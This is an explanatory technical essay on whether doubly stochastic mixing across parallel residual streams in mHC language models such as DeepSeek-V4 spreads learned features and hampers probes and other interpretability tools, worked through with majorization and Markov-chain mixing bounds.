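# Does norm-preserving mixing across residual streams make learned features harder to localize?

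## Parallel residual streams and what it means to localize a feature

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each block of the network computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Much of what researchers know about the inside of language models comes from searching the residual stream for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as the language of a text. Localizing a feature means finding where in the network the model represents it.

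In 2026 several developers released large models that keep parallel residual streams, usually four, and recombine them at every block with a matrix of averaging weights. Averaging makes the streams more alike, so a feature that starts in one stream may end up spread thinly over all of them, and the established tools might no longer find it. Whether that happens depends on how strongly the models mix their streams and on what counts as finding a feature.

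### The shared vector and the tools for searching it

In an ordinary transformer each sublayer, that is, one attention or feed-forward block together with its residual connection, performs the update

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l),$$

where $x_l$ is the residual stream before sublayer $l$, a vector with $d$ entries, and $F_l$ is the block's own computation. Chaining the updates gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} F_k(x_k).$$

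At any depth, then, the residual stream is the token's embedding (its initial vector) plus the outputs of all the blocks so far, each with a coefficient of exactly one. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the stream as a shared channel through which the components exchange information. The formula leaves out the normalization before each block, but they note that for a fixed input, normalization roughly rescales the stream, which can still be written as a sum.

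Every component writes to the same vector, so researchers look for features there, usually as directions. If a feature corresponds to a direction $v$, the inner product of $v$ with the activation measures how strongly the feature is present. The architecture doesn't single out individual entries of the vector, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model. Models also appear to represent many more features than the vector has entries, by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation, since researchers have also found features with curved or otherwise nonlinear geometry.

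The oldest tool is the probe, a simple and usually linear classifier trained to read a property from activations. If a linear probe trained on the stream after layer 10 can distinguish French text from English, the information is there in linear form, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features without labels. It encodes an activation as a long list of numbers, almost all zero, called a code. It then reconstructs the activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, weighted by those numbers. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the code. Researchers then work out what each direction stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. A crosscoder extends this method to several places in the network. It reconstructs the activations at all of those places from a single code, so each feature has one direction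 per place, and the relative lengths of these directions show where the feature is mainly located.

Activation patching tests whether an activation causally affects the output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in, say, one noun, copies a single activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. Circuit tracing goes further by following how features or components influence one another on the way to the output. The result is a graph in which they are the nodes and the edges show how information flows between them. Circuit tracing relies heavily on the sum above. An early block can influence a later one directly because what the early block wrote is still in the stream when the later one reads it.

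Researchers developed all of these methods on models with one residual stream. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) say in *Ablate and Rescue* that most of the methods implicitly assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. Some of the adaptations are easy to describe, though. For example, in their patching experiments they copy the activation of one stream at one layer, whereas an ordinary experiment would copy the whole residual stream at that layer.

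### From one stream to several

In 2024 Defa Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections (HC), which widen the residual stream without widening the blocks. The state of a token becomes a matrix $X_l$ with $n$ rows, one for each stream, and the update becomes

$$X_{l+1} = H_l X_l + w_l^{\top} F_l(r_l X_l).$$

| Object | Shape | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| state $X_l$ | $n \times d$ | holds the $n$ streams, one per row |
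| read weights $r_l$ | $1 \times n$ | combine the streams into one input vector with $d$ entries |
| block $F_l$ | $d$ entries in, $d$ entries out | attention or feed-forward computation at the usual width |
| write weights $w_l$ | $1 \times n$ | distribute the block's output over the streams |
| mixer $H_l$ | $n \times n$ | recombines the streams along the residual path |

A sublayer feeds its block a weighted sum of the streams, replaces each stream with a weighted sum of all the streams, and adds the block's output to each stream, scaled by that stream's write weight. With $n = 1$ and all three coefficients equal to one, this is the ordinary residual update.

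The arithmetic adds little compute because $n$ is much smaller than $d$. Sebastian Raschka, who documents the architectures of released language models, gives $n = 4$ for both versions of DeepSeek-V4, with 7,168 entries per stream in the larger Pro model and 4,096 in Flash. Flash therefore has 16,384 state values per token but only 24 coefficients per sublayer: four read weights, four write weights and sixteen mixer entries. Most of the overhead comes from moving the wider state through memory.

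*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, describes how each sublayer computes these 24 numbers from the current state. The sublayer flattens the whole state into one long vector, normalizes it, then applies a linear map and adds a learned constant. The mixer therefore varies across tokens as well as sublayers, so the weights alone are not enough to determine how information from a given text will move between the streams.

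The V4 implementation first copies the token's embedding into all four streams, as Raschka describes. The streams start out identical, and a mixer whose rows sum to one would keep them identical. They become different only because the write weights are unequal. After the last block, a separate learned head combines the four streams into one vector, which goes through the final normalization and the projection onto the vocabulary.

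In the successor model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each sublayer combines its current streams using read weights that the preceding sublayer computed, and the final merge reuses the last set. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that the change was made to reduce memory traffic, which it helps halve in deployment, and reports a negligible loss in performance. The difference is small, but an interpretability researcher could easily overlook that the read weights applied at a sublayer are no longer a function of the state at that sublayer.

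### Why the mixers are doubly stochastic

Most of the reduction in training loss from hyper-connections comes from the learned mixer. In *mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) turned on the learned coefficients one kind at a time. The complete design lowered the training loss by 0.027, and the mixer alone accounted for 0.022 of that.

It is also the dangerous part. Chaining the multi-stream update over many sublayers gives

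$$X_L = \Big(H_{L-1}\cdots H_l\Big) X_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} \Big(H_{L-1}\cdots H_{k+1}\Big)\, w_k^{\top} F_k(r_k X_k).$$

Where the ordinary residual stream has a coefficient of one, this formula has a product of mixers, called the composite mixer. If nothing constrains the individual mixers, the product can grow or shrink with every factor. Xie and colleagues measured the composite mixer's largest row sum and largest column sum in a model with 27 billion parameters. The row sum gives the worst-case growth of the forward signal, and the column sum gives the same for the gradients that flow backward in training. These values peaked at around 3,000. The model's loss and gradients both jumped at about step 12,000 of training.

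Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) address this by forcing each mixer to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. Products of doubly stochastic matrices are also doubly stochastic, so the composite mixer is too, however deep the network is. The read and write weights have looser limits, between 0 and 1 for reading and between 0 and 2 for writing, which keep contributions from cancelling through opposite signs.

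The model produces such a matrix with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. It exponentiates the raw entries to make them positive, then repeatedly divides each column by its sum and then each row by its sum. For example, if exponentiation gives a two-stream matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), one round turns it into rows (0.60, 0.40) and (0.33, 0.67), whose columns sum to 0.93 and 1.07. Further rounds approach (0.63, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63), where every row and column sums to one.

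DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds. Because the row step comes last, the row sums are correct and the remaining error is in the column sums. This error accumulates over many sublayers. Xie and colleagues report a largest composite gain of about 1.6, which is above one but far below 3,000. Their 27-billion-parameter mHC model trained stably and ended with a loss 0.021 below that of the single-stream baseline.

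Both DeepSeek-V4 models, released in April 2026, use the design, and other developers soon adopted it. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, GLM-5.3-Flash has a V4-style residual path with four streams. Raschka's catalogue of released models, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, also lists Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, with four streams, and a 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies that uses a modified form of mHC. Peng and colleagues trained and published an mHC model with 781 million parameters, which is small enough for researchers to study without a data centre.

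The model card for Tencent's *Hy4 preview* lists "identity Hyper-Connections", which suggests that the mixer is fixed at the identity matrix, so that streams exchange information only through the blocks. On the model's discussion page, in *关于你的deepseek mHC可能不需要"m"* (roughly, "On 'your DeepSeek mHC may not need the m'"), the user gl12b asked why Tencent had not used mHC. The developers answered that the two designs were close in performance and internal stability, and that they chose the simpler one. If the mixer is indeed fixed at the identity, cross-stream mixing is less essential to these models than the early loss figures imply.

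### What the mixing preserves

Xie and colleagues list "Norm Preservation" first among the benefits of doubly stochastic mixers, and the design has become known as "norm-preserving". The phrase is misleading because the property they state under that heading is that the mixer's spectral norm is at most one, which means that mixing never lengthens the state but can shorten it. *DeepSeek-V4* uses a more accurate term, "non-expansive".

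What mixing does preserve becomes clear when one splits the state into two parts. Let $m$ be the stream mean, the average of the $n$ streams, and let $D$ hold the stream differences, what is left of each stream after subtracting that average. With $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, $X = \mathbf{1}m + D$. Since the rows of $H$ sum to one, $H\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$, and so

$$HX = \mathbf{1}m + HD.$$

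Since the columns sum to one as well, the rows of $HD$ still add up to zero, and the two parts stay perpendicular. Squared lengths therefore add:

$$\|HX\|^2 = n\|m\|^2 + \|HD\|^2 \;\le\; n\|m\|^2 + \sigma^2\|D\|^2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the second singular value of the mixer, the largest factor by which it can scale the differences between streams. It is at most one and usually less, so the mixer usually shrinks these differences while leaving the stream mean unchanged.

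Suppose a feed-forward block detects French text and adds a direction $v$ to the four streams with write weights 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A mixer with every entry equal to 1/4 would replace each weight with their mean, 0.5. This preserves the mean, but the overall length of the feature's contribution drops from about 1.62 to 1, and the feature is no longer concentrated in the first stream. The identity matrix would leave the weights unchanged, and another permutation matrix could move the whole 1.6 to a different stream. Permutation matrices, including the identity, are the only doubly stochastic matrices that preserve every length, and other designs drop the doubly stochastic requirement and use mixers that preserve length exactly.

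In real models, the column sums are still slightly off after 20 rounds of normalization, so the stream mean is preserved only approximately. A composite column sum of 1.6, for example, gives one early stream 1.6 times its proper weight in the later average. The mathematics also gives only an upper bound on $\sigma$, and doesn't determine how close a trained model stays to it. Xie and colleagues say that repeated mixing tends to blend the streams more and more, and they consider this feature fusion an advantage. But Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* that the mixers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash are close to the identity.

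### Four meanings of "localize"

The worry about spreading runs together several questions that have different answers. The French-text feature helps to keep them apart.

In mHC, it is reasonable to ask **which stream** the feature is in. The $d$ entries within a stream have no special standing, but the streams do, because the model limits each stream's read and write weights separately and requires non-negative mixing between streams. We can summarize how widely the feature is spread with the effective stream count, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each stream's share of the feature. The amounts 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 correspond to shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives a count of about 1.5. After complete averaging, the count is 4. The worry is that mixing can drive the count toward 4 for every feature, until no feature can be assigned to a single stream.

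The mixer doesn't change the direction $v$ that represents "French", because it acts across streams and never within them. It only recombines the amounts of $v$ in the four streams (1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1), so a probe can still look for $v$ in any stream after mixing. Mixing can cause trouble when features share a direction. A model with four streams could use $v$ for one feature in the first stream and a different feature in the second, and averaging would then merge the two. A milder problem arises when the four streams are treated as one long vector. The feature's direction then includes its pattern across the streams, which may differ from one French sentence to the next because the mixers depend on the input.

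Multiple streams also make it harder to locate a feature by **depth**. In a single-stream model, a researcher can train a probe at every layer and note where the feature first becomes readable. It then stays readable unless a later component writes over it. With several streams, the probe results are harder to interpret. Say the block at layer 10 writes "French" almost entirely to the first stream. A probe on the third stream might pick it up only at layer 14, because the mixers need that long to carry enough of it across, and the researcher would place the feature four layers too late. A feature that consists of a difference between streams can also fade below what a probe can detect, even though no component erased it.

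Finally, a researcher may want to know **which component wrote** the feature. The ordinary residual stream is a sum, so each block's contribution can in principle be separated out. In the multi-stream formula, a block's write weights and all the mixers in between act on its output before it reaches a later layer. The block's share in any one stream is a product of many input-dependent numbers, and if every stream ends up with a similar blend of everything, finding a feature in a particular stream doesn't show which component wrote it. The formula is still a sum, however, so a researcher who has recorded the coefficients for a given input can compute every term. Peng and colleagues do much the same when they store the mixing matrices from an undisturbed run and hold them fixed while they remove streams.

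Complete averaging would make it impossible to say which stream carries a feature, but would leave its direction $v$ unchanged. Of these questions, which stream carries the feature is also the easiest to leave unanswered, because $n$ is 4 in practice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers, hence 86 sublayers, so a researcher who has no idea which stream to examine has 344 combinations of sublayer and stream to search instead of 86. Four probes per sublayer would cover them, as would a single probe per sublayer on all 16,384 numbers. Finding the feature would therefore take at most about four times the work, provided that it still has a direction of its own.

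## What averaging does to one feature: the majorization argument

A block produces a single output vector, so what it writes for one feature is a direction $v$ multiplied by a list $a$ of $n$ stream weights. The first stream receives $a_1 v$, the second $a_2 v$, and so on. With $a$ as a column and $v$ as a row, the contribution is the $n \times d$ matrix $av$, and mixing turns it into

$$H(av) = (Ha)v.$$

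The mixer changes $a$ but not $v$. Once the model has computed $H$ for a token, mixing is linear, so each feature's weights change independently of the other features.

The remaining question is how a doubly stochastic matrix can change $a$, which is a short list of numbers. Mathematicians answered this long before transformers existed. *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis* (Dym and Katsnelson, 2007) traces the subject to a short 1923 paper by Schur that introduced averaging by such matrices.

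### When one list is more even than another

Take two lists of $n$ numbers with the same total and sort each in decreasing order. The list $a$ majorizes the list $b$ if, for every $m$, the $m$ largest entries of $a$ add up to at least as much as the $m$ largest entries of $b$:

$$a_{[1]} + \dots + a_{[m]} \;\ge\; b_{[1]} + \dots + b_{[m]} \qquad (m = 1, \dots, n-1).$$

In plain terms, the entries of $a$ are more dispersed than those of $b$ but have the same sum (Arnold, 2007, *Majorization*). Max Lorenz used this comparison in the early 1900s to describe how unevenly a population holds its wealth. Here, the streams correspond to the people and the feature to their wealth.

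Non-negative weights are easier to work with as shares of their total. The list (1, 0, 0, 0) majorizes every other list of four shares, and every list majorizes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Some pairs between these extremes are not comparable, meaning that neither list majorizes the other. For example, the largest share in (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) is greater than the largest in (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0), but the two largest shares in the first list add up to 0.8, compared with 0.9 in the second.

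### What a mixer can and cannot do to the weights

The central theorem, which Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya first published in 1929, states that $b = Ha$ for some doubly stochastic matrix $H$ exactly when $a$ majorizes $b$. *Unitarily invariant norms* (Garcia, Mashreghi and colleagues, 2026) gives a full proof, and the half that matters most here takes only a few lines to prove.

The sum of the $m$ largest entries of $Ha$ is $\sum_j t_j a_j$, where the $a_j$ are the old weights and each $t_j$ is the sum of $m$ entries from column $j$ of $H$. No $t_j$ exceeds 1 because the columns of $H$ sum to one, and the $t_j$ add up to $m$ because the rows also sum to one. Under these limits, the sum is largest when the $m$ largest old weights have coefficient 1 and the rest have coefficient 0. The $m$ largest new weights therefore never add up to more than the $m$ largest old ones.

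The proof needs both the rows and the columns to sum to one. If only the columns of a non-negative matrix do, the matrix could add all four streams into the first and set the others to zero, which would concentrate an evenly spread feature in one stream. A matrix with only the row constraint could overwrite the second stream with a copy of the third, so a feature with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) would survive in the first stream alone. The column sums of DeepSeek's mixers are slightly off from one, so the theorem is only approximate for them. The approximation is good for a single sublayer and rougher for long products of mixers.

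By the other half of the theorem, mixing can produce any more even list, so the constraint on the mixers rules out only concentration. Garcia and colleagues construct the matrix by averaging two streams at a time, which takes at most $n-1$ steps. For instance, (1, 0, 0, 0) can become (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) by way of (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0).

Researchers could use this to check their measurements. Suppose a feature's shares are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) at one depth and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0) at a later one. Neither list majorizes the other, so no doubly stochastic mixer, or product of such mixers, could have turned one into the other. Some block must have written to the feature in between, even though the effective stream count rose from 2.27 to 2.38, as it can under mixing.

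### Mixers as averages of permutations

Birkhoff proved in 1946 that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. A permutation matrix only reorders the streams, so the new weights $Ha$ are a weighted average of reorderings of the old ones. This consequence is named after Richard Rado.

The lists that mixing can reach from $a$ fill a solid whose corners are the reorderings of $a$, which Nathanson (2021) calls a permutohedron in *The Muirhead-Rado Inequality, 1 Vector Majorization and the Permutohedron*. For a feature that starts in one of four streams, the solid is a tetrahedron with one corner per stream and the even list at its centre. Once a mixer has moved the weights into the interior, their reorderings span a smaller solid inside the first, and further mixing cannot take them out of it. A permutation moves the weights from corner to corner without shrinking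 the solid, and another permutation can undo the move.

Some developers build mixers directly from Birkhoff's theorem. In a variant called mHC-lite, as *cmHC* (2026) describes it, a softmax (a function that turns arbitrary scores into positive weights summing to one) assigns a weight to each of the $n!$ permutations, and the mixer is their weighted average. Its rows and columns therefore each sum to exactly one, which removes the column error. The number of permutations is manageable for four streams, which have 24, but *go-mHC* (Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan, 2026) notes that eight streams would need 40,320.

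mHC-lite gives every permutation a positive weight, and standard mHC starts the Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure from exponentials, which are also positive. Neither design can therefore produce an exact permutation, not even the identity, so every mixer averages at least a little, though perhaps too little to matter.

### Why the effective stream count cannot fall

Let $f$ be a convex function, meaning that $f$ of an average is never more than the average of $f$. Each entry of $Ha$ is an average of the old weights, so

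$$\sum_i f\big((Ha)_i\big) \;\le\; \sum_i \sum_j H_{ij} f(a_j) \;=\; \sum_j f(a_j).$$

The inequality uses the row sums and the equality uses the column sums. Setting $f(x) = x^2$ shows that mixing cannot increase the sum of squared shares, so the effective stream count, which is one divided by that sum, cannot fall. Setting $f(x) = x \log x$ shows that the entropy of the shares, $-\sum_i a_i \log a_i$, cannot fall either. This entropy is zero for a feature in one stream and two bits for a feature spread evenly over four.

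Xie and colleagues do not prove that repeated mixing blends the streams "monotonically". Majorization proves this for one contribution, as long as only mixing acts on it after the block writes it. If all entries of the mixer are positive, the count strictly rises at every sublayer until the weights are equal.

Averaging raises the entropy of the shares, which describes how one feature is distributed over the streams, but lowers differential entropy. Differential entropy reflects how much volume the possible states occupy as the input varies, and averaging compresses that volume. *Resource-efficient Semantic Coding Schemes with Manifold-constrained Hyper-connections* (Fu and Xiao, 2026) uses mHC in an encoder for wireless transmission and shows that the mixing does not increase the differential entropy of the transmitted features.

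### A worked example with four streams

Consider a mixer that keeps 80 percent of each stream and replaces the rest with the average of all four:

$$H = 0.8\,I + 0.2\,\tfrac{J}{4},$$

where $I$ is the identity and $J$ is the matrix of ones. The diagonal entries are 0.85 and all others are 0.05. In Birkhoff's terms, $H$ is 85 percent identity plus 5 percent each of the three cyclic shifts of the streams. It is equally 85 percent identity plus 5 percent each of the three ways to swap the streams in two pairs. Dym and Katsnelson note that such decompositions are not unique in general, so one shouldn't read a particular one as the route by which information travelled.

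Let a block write a feature into the first stream only, so that $a = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, and apply the same mixer $k$ times. The average of the weights stays at 0.25. Their deviation from it, (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), shrinks by a factor of 0.8 each time. The squared length of the deviation starts at 0.75 and shrinks by 0.64, which gives

$$\text{effective stream count} = \frac{1}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.64^k}.$$

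| Mixers applied | Share in first stream | Share in each other stream | Effective stream count | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1.37 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 3.03 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 3.87 | 1.98 |

Ten mixers correspond to five transformer layers, so mixers that look mild individually nearly erase the stream assignment within a small part of a deep network. The count slightly overstates the loss. At 3.87 the feature seems equally spread across the streams, but the first stream still holds about one and a half times as much of it as any other.

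The numbers depend heavily on the 0.8. With 0.99 instead, ten mixers would raise the count only to 1.16, and all 86 sublayers of a model as deep as DeepSeek-V4-Flash would raise it to 2.61. Majorization determines the direction of the change but not its size, since even the identity matrix satisfies the theorem. According to a bound in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Li, Sha and Yang, 2026), the worked example is the slowest case for a mixer whose smallest entry is 0.05.

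### How new writing can reverse the spread

The argument applies to a single contribution from the moment a block writes it. Features already in the token's embedding are a special case. The model copies the embedding into all streams, so these features have a count of 4 from the start, and mixing cannot spread them further.

Most features of interest arise later, and several blocks may write to the same one. Li and colleagues track these writes by splitting the multi-stream update into two recursions, one for the mean of the streams and one for the differences between them. The mean accumulates the block outputs, each multiplied by the average of its write weights. The mixer shrinks the differences, but each new write adds to them unless its write weights are all equal. The theorem covers only the shrinking, not these additions.

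After ten mixers, the feature in the table has weights of about (0.33, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22) and a count of 3.87. If another block then adds one unit of $v$ to the first stream, the count drops to 2.08. If the block adds it to the second stream instead, the count drops to 2.35 and the feature now lies mostly in a stream where it did not begin. A block can also concentrate a feature by removing it from some streams, because the block's output can point along $-v$ even though the write weights are non-negative. For example, removing 0.22 from each of the last three streams leaves the feature only in the first stream, at a third of its original strength and with a count of 1.

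Over many sublayers, however, the stream mean comes to dominate. Suppose that every sublayer applied the worked mixer and then a block added one unit of $v$ to the first stream. Older contributions would even out across the streams and accumulate in the mean, while only the last few would remain concentrated in the first stream. The count would be 2.50 after ten sublayers and 3.96 after 86. A feature that the model keeps writing to one stream would therefore still end up almost evenly spread under this mixer, though more slowly. It would stay concentrated only if the writes grew with depth or came shortly before the measurement.

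### What the argument leaves open about direction

The quantities in the theorem depend only on $a$, so we cannot use majorization to show that a feature has become harder to find by its direction. In some streams, the feature becomes easier to find that way. The French-text feature starts with write weights of 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and after one pass through the mixer in the worked example its weights are 1.38, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. A probe that looks for $v$ in the third stream now receives almost twice the signal, while a probe on the first stream receives about 14% less.

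A feature's direction in the flattened state of $4d$ entries does change, because it includes the stream weights. For the feature in the table, the cosine similarity between the initial and later flattened directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular) is 0.99 after one mixer, 0.86 after five and 0.65 after ten, and it approaches 0.5. A probe fitted to the flattened state just after the write would therefore lose part of its signal, while a probe for $v$ on the sum of the streams would lose none.

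When several blocks write the same feature along different directions, majorization applies to each contribution separately. Suppose that, in response to French text, one block writes $v_1$ to the first stream and another writes a perpendicular direction $v_2$ to the second. After complete averaging, every stream contains the same blend of $v_1$ and $v_2$, so the direction that best detects "French" in the first stream has changed, even though the mixer altered neither $v_1$ nor $v_2$.

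Some features may consist of a contrast between streams, with weights such as (1, −1, 0, 0). The theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya still holds for negative weights, provided the mixer's entries are nonnegative, but the weights sum to zero, so shares and the effective stream count have no meaning. Under the worked mixer, this feature becomes (0.8, −0.8, 0, 0) and then (0.64, −0.64, 0, 0). It stays in the same two streams but fades to about a tenth of its original strength after ten mixers.

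## How fast stream differences fade and what a probe can still recover

Majorization determines the direction in which mixing changes a feature's weights, but not how fast they change. Markov chain theory gives the rate, which matters when training a probe because a difference between streams is still measurable at a tenth of its original size, but not at a billionth.

### Mixing time

A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the states are the streams. We can picture a feature as grains of sand that all start in the first stream. At each sublayer, a grain in stream $j$ moves to stream $i$ with probability $H_{ij}$. These probabilities add up to one because column $j$ does. Nothing in the model moves at random, but the expected fraction of grains in each stream equals the feature's share there.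 Because the rows also sum to one, an even distribution over the streams stays even.

Total variation distance is the usual measure of how far a list of shares is from even. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each share and an even share, which equals the fraction of the sand that would have to change streams to make the shares even. The mixing time is the number of steps, from the worst possible start, until this distance falls to some threshold, by convention often 1/4.

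For the worked mixer, which keeps 80 percent of each stream and replaces the rest with the average, the distance after $k$ steps is

$$0.75 \times 0.8^k.$$

The distance is 0.307 after four mixers and 0.246 after five, so the mixing time is five mixers, or two and a half transformer layers. The threshold is lenient, since after five mixers the first stream still holds half of the feature, three times as much as any other stream. Getting the distance down to 0.01 takes 20 mixers.

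### Products of different mixers

A trained model uses a different mixer at every sublayer, which makes the chain time-inhomogeneous. Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga (2010), in *Merging and stability for time inhomogeneous finite Markov chains*, wrote that almost nothing was known about how quickly such chains forget their starting point. They replace mixing time with merging time, the number of steps until any two starting distributions have become nearly the same, since in general the chain has no fixed distribution to settle into. Doubly stochastic mixers are a much easier case because they all leave the even distribution unchanged. Merging then means becoming even, and the general theorem that Saloff-Coste and Zúñiga state reduces to

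$$\text{distance from even after } k \text{ mixers} \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\;\sigma(H_1)\,\sigma(H_2)\cdots\sigma(H_k),$$

where $\sigma(H)$ is the mixer's second singular value. With four streams and the worked mixer, the right-hand side is $2 \times 0.8^k$. It falls below 1/4 only at the tenth mixer, twice the true mixing time, but it has the correct rate of decay.

Another way to bound the product is Dobrushin's coefficient, which one can read off the entries of the matrix:

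$$\delta(H) = 1 - \min_{i<j} \sum_{s} \min(H_{is}, H_{js}).$$

To compute the coefficient, find the two rows that overlap least, add up the smaller of their two entries in each position, and subtract the total from one. In the worked mixer, any two rows share 0.05 in each of the four positions, so the overlap is 0.2 and the coefficient is 0.8. *Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient for Markov operators on cones* (Gaubert and Qu, 2013) explains that the coefficient is the largest fraction of the gap between a list's largest and smallest entries that can remain after the matrix is applied. For a feature, that is the gap between the stream that holds most of it and the stream that holds least. The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients. It is zero only when all rows of the product are identical, and then every stream receives the same blend. *Diffusion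 of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models* uses such coefficients to measure how quickly a Markov model loses information about its initial state.

The second singular value can detect slow mixing that Dobrushin's coefficient misses. Suppose each stream exchanges 10 percent with its neighbours in a line, so that the first row is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and the last is (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9). These rows don't overlap, so the coefficient is 1 and doesn't guarantee any shrinkage, although the second singular value is 0.94. But Dobrushin's coefficient requires only that the rows sum to one. DeepSeek's normalization ends with a row step, so the bound on the gap holds for its mixers with no allowance for the column error.

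*cmHC* guarantees a minimum rate at which stream differences fade. It replaces a learned mixer $H$ with $\lambda' H + (1-\lambda')J/n$, which blends $H$ with complete averaging, so the Dobrushin coefficient of the composite mixer is at most the product of the $\lambda'$ values. The mixer in the worked example has this form, with $H$ equal to the identity and $\lambda' = 0.8$.

### The two-channel theorem

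These bounds describe what happens to weights that are already in the streams. The blocks also keep writing, and Li and colleagues prove a theorem that puts both in one place. Let $u_l = F_l(r_l X_l)$ be the output of a block and $\bar w_l$ the average of its write weights. The multi-stream update is equivalent to

$$m_{l+1} = m_l + \bar w_l\, u_l, \qquad D_{l+1} = H_l D_l + \big(w_l^{\top} - \bar w_l \mathbf{1}\big)\, u_l,$$

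with $m$ for the stream mean and $D$ for the stream differences, as before.

The mixer appears only in the equation for the differences. Along the residual path, the mean is an ordinary residual stream with $d$ entries, to which each block adds its output multiplied by a number between 0 and 2.

The two equations are still coupled through the blocks. A block's input $r_l X_l$ contains the mean and, unless the read weights are all equal, some of the differences between streams. A block can therefore read a difference while it is still strong and write a result computed from it into the mean, where that result will last.

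How fast the differences fade depends on the smallest entry of the mixer. Call it $h$ and subtract it from every entry. The remaining matrix has non-negative entries, and its rows and columns each sum to $1-nh$, so it is $1-nh$ times some doubly stochastic matrix $R$:

$$H = nh\,\frac{J}{n} + (1-nh)\,R.$$

The averaging matrix $J/n$ turns the differences into zero, and $R$ cannot lengthen them. What is left has at most $1-nh$ times the original length, and hence

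$$\sigma(H) \le 1 - nh.$$

For the worked mixer, $h = 0.05$ and the bound gives 0.8, which is the exact value.

Li and colleagues define the horizon as $1/(1-\sigma)$. After that many mixers, at most 37 percent of a difference between streams remains. They describe the extra width of an mHC model as a fading memory of recent block outputs, added to a standard residual network. The table gives the horizon for three mixers that, like the one in the worked example, keep a fraction $\sigma$ of each stream and replace the rest with the average of all four.

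| Second singular value | Smallest entry | Horizon (mixers) | Mixing time | Difference left after 10 mixers | Difference left after 86 mixers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 0.107 | 0.000000005 |
| 0.92 | 0.02 | 12.5 | 14 | 0.43 | 0.0008 |
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 100 | 110 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The middle row corresponds to an example from Li and colleagues. If every entry of every mixer is at least 0.02, less than 0.091 of a stream difference remains after 30 mixers, and every entry of the composite mixer is within 0.091 of 1/4. Early sublayers then affect late ones almost entirely through the mean of the streams.

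They also multiplied together mixers generated from random numbers. Even when those numbers varied widely enough to make the mixers quite uneven, each mixer shrank the differences between streams to about 0.55 of their previous size, and within 25 mixers the differences had fallen by a factor of a million. A mixer that keeps every difference nearly intact must be close to a permutation, and plain gradient descent changes a mixer only slowly there.

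Even a small exchange between streams shrinks their differences. *JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections* (2026) shows this for every small doubly stochastic step away from the identity. To a first approximation, the average squared singular value on the differences drops by $2/(n-1)$ times the sum of the off-diagonal entries. In the worked mixer these entries add up to 0.6, so the formula predicts a drop of 0.4. The actual drop is 0.36, from 1 to 0.64.

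We cannot tell from the mathematics which row of the table a trained model resembles, and the reports seem at first to conflict. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) finds that trained doubly stochastic mixers are near the identity. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* reports that layers 22 to 42 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly carry each stream forward separately. But Xie and colleagues published composite mixers that are nearly uniform.

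### What the mean and the full set of streams retain

A linear probe scores each token. The simplest version averages these scores over the text, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses it as a baseline. With four streams, a researcher can apply the probe to one stream, to their mean or to all four together, and mixing affects each option differently.

Mixing doesn't affect a probe on the mean of the streams. When a block writes "French" along $v$ with weights 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean gains $0.5v$ immediately, and later mixers don't change that contribution. A researcher who probes the mean therefore avoids the delay that can mislead someone who probes only the third stream. Later blocks add their own outputs to the mean and may obscure or overwrite the feature, as they can in an ordinary transformer.

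A pure contrast, with weights such as (1, −1, 0, 0), cancels out in the mean. A single block in an mHC model cannot write one because its write weights are positive, so it always adds some of its output to the mean. A pure contrast requires at least two writes that point in opposite directions along $v$ and go mainly to different streams. Such features may exist, but the architecture does not produce them by default.

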